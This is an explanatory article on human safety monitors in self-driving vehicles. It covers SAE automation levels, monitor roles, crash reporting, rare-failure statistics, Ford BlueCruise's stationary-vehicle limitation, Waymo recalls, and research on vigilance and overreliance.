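# Human safety monitors in self-driving vehicles: the division of labour with the machine, rare failures and responsibility for crashes

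## What does a human safety monitor do?

A human safety monitor watches for mistakes by an automated vehicle and corrects them. Most safety monitors are ordinary car owners, sitting behind the wheel while software steers and controls the speed. Others are paid to do the work, either inside a test vehicle or robotaxi (a taxi that drives itself) or at a desk in a remote centre. The car owner may have a second or two to brake for something the software has missed, while the desk worker may have time to study a camera image before telling a stationary taxi that the object in its lane is an empty bag.

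What the person has to do depends on what the machine does, and engineers describe that by taking driving apart.

### The parts of the driving task

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineers' association. Its standards are voluntary, but US regulators have adopted its terms. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists the work a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights, horn or gestures. The list excludes deciding where to go and when to set off.

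Most of the work of driving can be divided between person and machine as two parts. The first is controlling steering and speed to keep the car moving along its lane at a sensible distance from the car in front. The second is watching for and responding to whatever the car meets on the way, from faded lane markings to a dog.

A person or system must also serve as the fallback, taking over the driving or bringing the car to a stable stop when something breaks or the car is about to leave the conditions its makers designed it for. A system that can drive cannot necessarily do this. For example, it may handle a motorway traffic jam competently but have no safe way to cope with losing its radar.

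A self-driving system's operating domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, which can include road types, speeds, weather and time of day. Some domains are very narrow. In November 2020 Japan approved the world's first production car that could drive while its user looked away. According to SIP-adus, the Japanese government's research programme on automated driving, that system worked only on expressways, would start only below 30 km/h and ran up to about 50 km/h, which in practice limited it to traffic jams.

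### How Levels 2, 3 and 4 divide the work

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive anywhere a person can). At Level 1, the system helps with either steering or speed. The monitor's job changes most between Levels 2, 3 and 4.

At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed, and the driver does the rest. The system monitors some of its surroundings, as it must to follow another car, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events. The driver must handle those events and take over immediately whenever needed, whether or not an alert sounds.

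Ford's BlueCruise is a typical Level 2 system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US crash investigator, describes the version in Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). On certain mapped highways, the driver can take both hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph (129 km/h). A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the system gives an alert if the driver looks away from the road for five seconds. Under Ford's manual, drivers are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times, even when their hands are off the wheel.

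At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all of the driving within its operating domain, including watching the road. The person may look away but must be ready to take over. When the system detects a fault or approaches the edge of its domain, it issues a takeover request, the signal that the person must resume driving, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. In describing a new international standard for Level 3 motorway driving, METI, Japan's industry ministry, likewise says that the person need not hold the wheel or constantly watch the road while the system is working properly.

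A Level 3 user has a lighter duty, which SAE International compares to noticing a ringing telephone without having been watching it. The user must be ready to respond to obvious mechanical trouble as well as takeover requests. They should react if a tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to one side, but they aren't expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror. If the user doesn't respond to a takeover request, some cars will stop in their lane, but a Level 3 system cannot guarantee a safe stop in every case.

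A Level 4 (high automation) system is designed to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre when it cannot continue and nobody takes over. The vehicle may simply stop in its current lane, or it may switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and summon help. Anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep.

The current edition of SAE International's taxonomy, revised in September 2026, adds plainer descriptions of the levels. Level 2 requires "continual driver supervision", Level 3 needs a human to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction, and Level 4 does not need a human to drive "to mitigate risk". SAE International warns that these descriptions are not the definitions.

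An automation level describes how the manufacturer intends the human and the system to divide the driving, not how well either does its share. SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could establish a system's level conclusively. A Level 2 driver who ignores the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback, despite being unable to take over. Likewise, a prototype that its makers intend to be Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a paid employee sits in it, ready to grab the wheel.

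### The human roles

The supervising driver is the ordinary driver of a Level 2 car, who must watch the road constantly. A Level 3 user also sits in the driver's seat but does not have to watch anything until the car issues a takeover request or obviously malfunctions. A safety operator is someone a company pays to ride in an automated test vehicle or robotaxi and intervene when needed. The vehicle usually has a system intended for Level 4, but the company is not yet ready to rely on it alone, so the operator must watch as closely as a supervising driver does.

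Two more roles exist outside the vehicle. A remote assistant answers the vehicle's requests for help or suggests a path, but the vehicle still drives itself. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium that publishes best practices for automated vehicles, describes this as guidance without direct control. A remote driver, or teleoperator, steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle over a data link.

| Role | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must act when something fails | How quickly | What the person can physically do |
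|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | System | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver | At once, with or without an alert | Steer, brake, accelerate, switch the system off |
| Level 3 user | System | System | User, after a takeover request or an obvious malfunction | Within seconds; the system normally drives on meanwhile | The same, after turning back to the road |
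| Safety operator (usually a Level 4 system under test) | System | System and operator | Operator, although the design includes an automatic fallback | At once | The same in a vehicle with ordinary controls; less in one without them |
| Remote assistant (Level 4) | System | System | System | No real-time deadline; the vehicle can stop and wait | Send information or suggest a path; no steering or braking |
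| Remote driver | Remote driver | Remote driver, typically through cameras | Remote driver | At once, with the delay of the data link on top | Steer, brake and accelerate from a distance |

The last column depends on the vehicle as well as the role. Makers of vehicles meant only for automated driving can leave out the steering wheel and pedals, and US rules are making this easier. In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, moved to drop the manual brake pedal requirement for fully automated vehicles (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles*, 2026). A person in a vehicle without a brake pedal can stop it only with whatever other control the maker has provided.

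The definitions are hardest to apply to remote work. In an interview with the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the chair of the SAE committee that defines the levels gave the example of a driverless vehicle that needs help to pass an obstacle. If a person in the operations centre steers it past with a joystick, the system is Level 3, because it has fallen back on a human driver. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle makes the manoeuvre on its own, it is Level 4. The level depends on whether the vehicle needs the human to drive. If a Level 4 delivery vehicle parks itself safely after a fault and a remote driver then brings it home, it remains Level 4.

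Britain's standards body puts more weight on urgency. According to BSI (2023), a person who watches the road from afar in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions can be a remote driver, even without ever touching a steering control. European Union rules include a role similar to the remote assistant, the "remote intervention operator". According to the regulation, as quoted by DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, this person is outside the vehicle and "shall not drive" it.

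### An ordinary intervention, step by step

Suppose a driver is supervising a Level 2 system as it follows another car on a motorway at 110 km/h. The road bends, the car in front slows, and the system fails to keep its distance. The system sounds no alert because it has not detected a problem.

The driver first has to notice the gap shrinking and know roughly what gap the system normally keeps, because a person supervising automation has to watch both the road and the automation.

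The driver must then decide whether to intervene. The system may be about to brake a little late, as it perhaps did on the last bend, or it may not brake at all. Waiting to find out is dangerous because the car covers about 30 metres every second at this speed. The driver must also choose between braking and steering, depending on what is behind and alongside the car.

Taking control is mechanically simple. The driver presses the brake, and a Level 2 system has to disengage immediately when the driver wants it to. The driver then does all the driving, including the steering that the software had been doing.

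Last, the car may log the event. The amount of data kept varies by manufacturer because no US federal rule requires cars to record partial-automation data. The Fords that the NTSB examined could store limited information about BlueCruise and send data to the company if the owner had consented. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars to record, among other things, when automation was available and in use, what alerts the driver received and which faults occurred.

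Some other roles divide these steps differently. At Level 3, the system is supposed to notice the problem and the person to do the rest. With remote assistance, the vehicle detects that it cannot proceed, and a human helps it decide what to do without taking control. A safety operator follows the same steps as a supervising driver, but the operator's employer can use the log of takeovers to find where the software may need work.

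### Who hears about it

If the driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, federal agencies may never learn of it. After a crash, NHTSA and the NTSB may both become involved. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. The NTSB investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot enforce them. In its 2026 report on BlueCruise, the NTSB made recommendations to NHTSA, the Department of Transportation and Ford.

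NHTSA has collected crash reports on automation under its Standing General Order since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires listed manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on US public roads if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. This window covers cases where a human monitor grabbed the wheel just before impact.

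A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag went off. For Levels 3 to 5, companies must also report within five days if a vehicle was towed away, and must report most lesser property damage monthly. The monthly requirement doesn't cover Level 2 systems. Minor crashes in supervised Level 2 cars can therefore go unreported, so the order's count of failures that monitors didn't catch is probably incomplete. Companies also don't have to report times when a monitor stepped in and the car hit nothing, so the order provides no count of the failures monitors caught.

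Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the narrative of the crash and whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes redactions in the public filings on Tesla's consumer systems. The order is still in force, and in May 2026 NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years.

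### One brand of software, several roles

A product's name is a poor guide to the human's job. Tesla sells customers a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but whoever sits behind the wheel is a supervising driver and has to watch the road throughout.

Tesla also runs a robotaxi service on its full self-driving software. In April 2026 it extended the service to Dallas and Houston without human safety drivers, according to the OECD's *Tesla Launches Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Dallas and Houston*. A customer in one of those cars is a passenger with no duty to watch anything. On rides where Tesla put an employee aboard to watch, that employee was a safety operator. Tesla later removed these monitors from some of its cars.

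The difference arises because SAE International bases the level on the feature in use and the role its maker intends for the human, not on the make of car. An owner who watches a film in a supervised Tesla is therefore still its driver, and a robotaxi does not become a Level 2 car when an employee supervises it. NHTSA's reporting order likewise counts an automated driving system as one "regardless of the presence of a safety operator". NHTSA found that companies had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and it is working with them to correct the data.

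In late 2026, the supervising driver is by far the most common of these roles, found in cars from Tesla, Ford and many other makers. Level 3 users are much rarer, though Mercedes-Benz and BMW have both equipped cars for them. Safety operators still ride in vehicles under test. Remote assistants support robotaxis that carry paying passengers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February the company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, and that none of them drove the cars. Remote driving is less common and less visible. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported a Tesla filing to NHTSA that involved a remote operator, which suggests that people outside the car play some part in Tesla's service too.

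## Which failures are left for the monitor to catch?

The failures left for a safety monitor are mostly rare and have little in common. Test vehicles run into the frequent ones every day, so developers find them early and fix them before they sell the car or open the taxi service. Many odd situations remain. One led to a recall in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo robotaxi was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily obstructed the officer, and the car had a collision. A test programme could run for years without producing that sequence of events.

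### Why fixing failures one at a time can be slow

Suppose a system has 1,000 types of failure, each of which occurs once in 10 million miles on average. Together they produce one failure every 10,000 miles. If engineers completely fix one type, they remove 0.1% of the failures and raise the average distance between failures from 10,000 miles to 10,010.

An owner who drives this car 10,000 miles a year will see about one failure a year, but will see any particular type only about once in 1,000 years. The owner therefore learns little about the next failure from the last one.

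Engineers learn faster from a fleet. In 10 million miles it would have about 1,000 failures, but some types would turn up two or three times and about 37% of types would not turn up at all. If engineers fixed everything they had seen, the fleet would then go about 27,000 miles between failures. Another 10 million miles and another round of fixes would raise that to about 74,000, though the second round would find far fewer new types than the first.

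In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that driving a vehicle and fixing its failures might never make it safe enough if the surprises on real roads have a heavy tail. In a heavy tail, very rare types of surprise together make up a large share of the total.

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) illustrated the argument by comparing two systems that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. The first has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, engineers would see every type about ten times, and with luck they would fix them all. The second has 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Over the same billion miles, engineers would see only 1% of the types, and fixing those would increase the distance between surprises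 from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The two systems have the same failure rate at the start of testing, but they differ in how often surprising failures repeat. If nearly every surprising failure is new, most of the danger still comes from types of failure that nobody has seen.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on an online forum, attributes the many types of rare failure to the number of ways a situation can vary. A road scene combines weather, lighting, road layout, objects and the behaviour of other people. If only 20 features could each be unusual, there would be 190 possible pairs of unusual features and 1,140 sets of three. On this view, each rare problem is different in kind, so fixing one does not help with the others. Rarity also makes the software harder to train. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) points out that dangerous events are so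 uncommon in ordinary driving that most of the recorded data contains little information about them.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that each fix covers only one type. Better recognition of traffic cones, for example, should help in thousands of scenes no test car has encountered. Koopman accepts that developers can generalise from what they have seen to whole classes of unusual situation, and the slides put a question mark after the claim that the real world has a heavy tail. Only experience can show how far fixes carry over, and robotaxi fleets now have a good deal of it.

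### How much driving shows that a failure is rare

A fleet that has driven *n* miles without a particular event, such as a fatal crash, may just have been lucky, and the true rate probably isn't zero. If events happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is $e^{-rn}$, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A rate above 3/*n* would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time, so 3/*n* is roughly the 95% upper bound on the rate.

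To show that an event happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without one. If the event happens once along the way, the fleet has to drive about 470 million miles in total.

The argument entered the field with *Driving to safety*, a study from the research institute RAND in which Kalra and Paddock (2016) found that automated vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. Human drivers already have a low death rate. According to figures in Fortune (2016), the US had 32,028 road deaths over about 3 trillion miles in 2013, or just over one per 100 million miles. The larger totals come from requiring more precision. Measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20% requires observing about 100 deaths, which would take roughly 9 billion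 miles.

The test fleets of 2016 would have needed tens or hundreds of years to cover such distances. Paddock said in a company statement quoted by Fortune that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. The study concluded that test driving alone could not show that a vehicle was safe in these respects before it went on sale.

Waymo has since driven about 200 times as far without a human driver. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports a total of 271 million miles by September 2026, and *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that the total grows by about 50 million a quarter. If a type of event has never happened in those 271 million miles, the upper bound on its rate is now 1.1 per 100 million miles.

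Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to measure their safety on more common events. Waymo says that they had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 such crashes against an expected 1,025, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The comparison is Waymo's own, but an independent study covering about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Evidently a fleet can become much safer than human drivers overall despite a long list of rare failures.

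The mileage is much weaker evidence about any single rare failure. A type of failure that occurs on average once in a billion miles has a 76% chance of not occurring in 271 million miles. The total also pools many versions of the software, and the newest may lack an old fault or have a new one. Miles driven with a safety monitor aboard are weaker evidence still, because crashes the monitor prevented are not counted.

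The formula also assumes that failures are independent, and in a fleet they often aren't. Every car runs the same software, so if one can't handle a situation, the next one to arrive probably can't either. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman gives the example of a power cut that puts out all of a city's traffic lights. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis cope, the other 20 are in trouble at the same time.

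### Known and unknown hazards in the safety standards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, is one of two safety standards that deal directly with failures nobody has seen yet. It covers hazards that arise even though the sensors and software work as intended, either because the design is not good enough for the situation or because the driver misuses the system in a way the designers could have foreseen. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

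Two of those groups matter for safety: the known hazardous scenarios and the unknown hazardous ones. Developers are supposed to reduce the known group by improving the design or restricting where the system may be used. They reduce the unknown group by searching for hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation, test tracks and road driving. Once a scenario is found, engineers can work on it. In the invented example above, the first 10 million miles would make about 630 types known and leave about 370 unknown. The standard requires evidence that the risk from the remaining unknown scenarios is acceptably low. It doesn't require developers to find them all, which would be impossible.

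Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard from the US organisation UL for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the company to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The standard lists many hazards to consider, but the list cannot be complete, so the company must also keep checking its assumptions once the vehicles are on the road. For instance, if the safety case assumes that cars almost never enter closed lanes, the company has to count how often they do and revise the argument if the count is too high.

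Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the terminology of industry safety standards still focuses on reducing the risk from specific, identified hazards and carries over assumptions from vehicles with a human supervisor. Those assumptions matter a great deal for safety monitors, because when a person is behind the wheel, a manufacturer can leave the unknown hazards and some of the known ones to that person.

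### A failure that Ford built in by choice

Ford's adaptive cruise control, which handles speed and following distance for the BlueCruise system, has a known hazard of this kind. Ford designed it not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h), even if the sensors have detected them. The NTSB reports that "stationary" means the sensors have never registered the object as moving. At those speeds, the cruise control can therefore respond to a car that brakes to a halt ahead, but not to one that was already stopped when it came into view.

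The reason is false alarms. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up reflections from signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, which can look like a stopped car. The faster the car goes, the further ahead it has to detect obstacles, and the more likely it is to misidentify one. If the car then brakes hard on a clear motorway, the driver behind may run into it.

With a given set of sensors, engineers can reduce false alarms only by accepting more missed obstacles, and vice versa. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in a million miles a car passes 500,000 signs, bridges and other fixed objects, and comes upon five vehicles stopped in its lane. If the software mistakes only one fixed object in 10,000 for a stopped car, it will brake for nothing 50 times and for a good reason at most five times. If engineers require stronger evidence before the car brakes, false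 alarms might fall to one in 2 million miles, but the car might then miss three of the five stopped vehicles.

The evidence a safety system needs before it acts depends on how harmful a mistake would be. The Fords in the NTSB's investigation also had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both separate from the cruise control. A needless chime is only annoying, so the warning requires less certainty, and radar alone can trigger it for moving objects. Automatic braking requires a high level of confidence from camera and radar together because a needless emergency stop is dangerous. In one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the combined sensors detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to trigger the brakes. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle at night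 at highway speed.

Between 65 mph and BlueCruise's hands-free limit of 80 mph, only the driver or the emergency braking can keep the car from hitting a vehicle stopped in its lane. The driver can switch the emergency braking off and still use BlueCruise. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph cut-off. A driver who has watched the car slow smoothly for stopped traffic at 50 mph has good reason to expect the same at 70 mph.

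Ford says its handling of false detections is consistent with the rest of the industry, and the safety tests of the time gave carmakers little incentive to do better at these speeds. When Ford built the cars, the US government's consumer ratings tested emergency braking for a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph, and the European equivalent went up to about 50 mph. From September 2029, a new US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in darkness as well as daylight, and at least begin braking at up to about 90 mph.

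Even late braking can make a crash much less severe. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it braked hard from 146 feet (45 metres) away. By one estimate the NTSB cites, the slower impact would cut the probability of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. But the rule doesn't cover how the cruise control itself behaves, and tens of millions of older cars will stay on the road.

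### Which backstop can catch which failure

The Ford example shows that whether anyone can catch a failure depends on more than how rare it is. Three other properties matter.

Failures differ first in whether the system announces them. An announced failure comes with an alert, a takeover request or a call for remote help. A silent failure comes with none of these because the system has not detected that anything is wrong with its driving, though it may have detected the obstacle. For example, Ford's software can register a stationary car and continue at 70 mph without sounding an alert.

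Failures also differ in how quickly they become dangerous. Somebody who was not watching has enough time to look up, understand the scene and act if the failure is slow, but a fast one leaves a second or two, in which only a person who is already watching or the vehicle itself can respond.

Finally, a failure may occur inside or outside the operating domain. A Level 3 or Level 4 system is supposed to handle driving within its domain, so a failure there is a defect for the manufacturer to fix. No system should be driving outside its domain. A Level 4 vehicle should detect the boundary and stop, but many Level 2 systems will keep running on roads their makers did not design them for.

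| Failure | Example inside the operating domain | Example outside it | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced and slow | A dirty sensor makes the car report that it will soon have to stop | The car gives notice that its mapped area ends in a mile | Supervising driver, Level 3 user or safety operator; a Level 4 vehicle's own safe stop, with a remote assistant to help it on its way |
| Announced and fast | A radar fails in dense traffic | The car runs into a bank of thick fog and sounds an alert | A driver or operator who is already watching; a Level 4 vehicle's own safe stop; a remote assistant is too late |
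| Silent and slow | A robotaxi drives past a closure sign into an empty, coned-off lane | Snow gradually covers the lane markings and the car begins to drift | A driver or operator in the car; a remote assistant only if someone or something else raises the alarm; no safe stop, because nothing triggers it |
| Silent and fast | The car does not slow for a vehicle stopped in its lane | A lorry crosses in front of a system designed for roads without junctions | A driver or operator who is watching and ready to brake; emergency braking, if its sensors are confident enough; a remote assistant cannot help |

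Human monitors matter most when a failure is fast and comes without warning, but these failures also give them the least time to react. Supervising drivers and safety operators have to be ready for them at all times. A Level 3 user, who may be reading, can do almost nothing about them, so the system has to be good enough to make them very rare.

A remote assistant depends on the vehicle to request help, so remote assistance suits situations where the vehicle can detect that it needs help and can wait safely. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" of dealing with rare situations, but thinks the industry needs to get serious about how well it works. Its capacity is also limited. When Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, a power cut that left 2% of the fleet needing help would have produced 60 requests at once.

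When a car does not flag a failure, outsiders may be the first to notice it. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with links to three videos as evidence. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes the review that the agency opened in October to decide whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is correct, the cars flagged nothing because their software detected nothing abnormal in their driving.

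### How a robotaxi company finds and patches a rare failure

When nobody is in the driver's seat, a robotaxi company has to find silent failures by examining what its cars have done. Two Waymo recalls from 2026 are examples. Such recalls seldom require taking the cars to a garage, since the company owns them and can change their software or permitted routes remotely.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation. One event was enough to reveal the hazard, and Waymo's first remedy was to exclude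 it from the cars' operating domain while engineers developed a permanent fix.

The second case took longer to resolve. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on a single day, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned motorway construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In some circumstances the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. Waymo restricted motorway driving again and decided on a recall in June.

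By 29 June all the affected cars had new software that recognised construction zones better and gave them higher priority. The software also made a car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in one, and Waymo made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone anyway. With these last two changes, a car that still makes the mistake can slow down and alert a remote assistant, who then has a chance to help, instead of failing at speed and without warning.

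The cars had already begun returning to motorways on 25 June. But Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The old fault may have survived the patch, or different faults may have caused the same behaviour, as one would expect from the heavy-tail argument.

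At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's cars would have covered about 22 million miles in those 40 days, with one closed-lane incident every 2 million miles. The rate per motorway mile must have been higher, because much of that driving was on city streets. At the fleet's average rate, a safety operator covering 40,000 miles a year would see one about every 50 years.

California's motor vehicle department nevertheless judged the repeated incursions into active work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways. Waymo then stopped using motorways anywhere in the US. It filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles and was still working on the remedy in late November.

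## Why do people miss rare failures?

Research points to four reasons people miss rare failures. Their attention fades during a long, quiet watch, their skill and awareness decline when a machine does the work, they stop checking a machine that has proved reliable, and when failures are rare, they become less ready to conclude that they have seen one. A driver can miss a failure even while wide awake and looking straight at it. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another, so coffee may help a drowsy driver but not one who is certain the car is about to brake.

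### Attention declines during a long watch

The research began with radar operators in the Second World War. British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips as the hours passed. According to the US National Academies' review *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth carried out.

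Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same decline, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. A fall of that size can greatly increase the number of missed signals. For example, someone whose detection rate drops from 95% to 85% misses three times as many.

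People are worse at detecting signals that are rare, come at irregular times or could appear anywhere, and all three apply to a driver supervising a Level 2 car on a motorway. But performance doesn't always decline over time. In some complicated tasks, with up to 36 places where a signal could appear, people did almost as well after several hours as at the start, though they missed signals throughout. Driving may be closer to these tasks than to watching Mackworth's dial, because a road is much more varied.

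Researchers at Texas Tech and Rice universities asked drivers in a simulated automated car to watch for hazards that the car could not detect. The drivers' ability to respond fell by as much as 21% over 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019). Co-author Pat DeLucia suggested in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that people may also grow complacent as they get used to the car doing the driving.

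Ordinary drivers get bored too, so a comparison with manual driving is more useful. Greenlee and colleagues made this comparison in another 40-minute simulator experiment, summarised in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026). Over the whole session, drivers detected hazards about equally well with and without Level 2 automation, but with automation their performance declined more steeply and they became worse at telling hazards from harmless events. The drivers only had to press a button when they saw a hazard, so the experiment can't show whether they would have braked in time.

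### Skill and awareness fade when the machine does the work

Many of the difficulties of supervising a self-driving car were already known from chemical plants and cockpits by the early 1980s. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator with the tasks they could not automate. The operator has to step in when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than normal operation, but has had less practice than before automation.

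Manual skill declines first. An experienced plant operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a novice when taking over. Most owners of Level 2 cars still drive by hand part of the time, so they probably keep most of their long-term skill. But steering can suffer even within a single trip. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which drivers who had let the car steer looked further down the road than manual drivers. When they took over to avoid an obstacle, they were less stable and came closer to a collision. In ordinary driving the eyes continually guide the hands, and automation interrupts this.

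People monitoring a machine also lose situation awareness, which is their knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a phone may have two seconds to do the same. Even a driver who was watching the road may have been thinking about something else. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) points out that minds tend to wander when driving is monotonous.

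Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured the effect of awareness on 57 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway while the drivers did a memory task, then beeped for them to take over seven seconds before it would have reached a crash blocking the lane. Across 466 takeovers, drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster. How well they drove after taking over depended more on whether they had mental capacity to spare.

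Bainbridge thought that a process whose failures develop within seconds needed a reliable automatic response, not just better preparation. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Carmakers have not held Level 2 systems to that standard and still depend on the driver to handle the silent, fast failures described in the last section.

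### Drivers stop checking a car that usually works

An alert, skilled person may still decide that the car does not need watching. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) treated overreliance as a form of misuse, in which people trust automation without monitoring it properly or use it where it was not designed to work. They also described the opposite error, disuse, in which people ignore or switch off a useful system, often because it has given too many false alarms. Ford made its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed. Making a system react less readily in this way may avoid disuse but encourage overreliance.

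Overreliance is partly a reasonable response to experience. A driver who has seen the car steer through thousands of bends has strong evidence that it will manage the next one, and checking takes effort. Bainbridge observed that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. But a long run of successes on ordinary bends is weak evidence that the car will handle an unusual one.

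*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a crash of this kind from December 2022. At 11 p.m. a car in Level 2 mode was driving along a straight, lit urban expressway towards a construction zone with cones, signs and a works vehicle with its tail lights on. The car gave no warning, the braking and steering came too late, and the car hit the back of the works vehicle. The paper attributes the crash partly to the driver's overreliance on the automation. The construction zone was easy to see, so an attentive driver would probably have slowed down well before reaching it.

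Overreliance can also affect drivers who keep watching. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues reported three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, run largely by researchers at Volvo Cars. For 30 minutes, the drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the test car did not respond.

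Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, a bag or a stationary car, while looking at it, so poor attention is hard to blame for these crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers expected the car to act and so did not understand that they needed to. The researchers call this an expectation mismatch. Drivers may be less anxious to avoid a bag than a car, so the 28% figure, which combines both, should not be read as the chance of hitting a stationary car.

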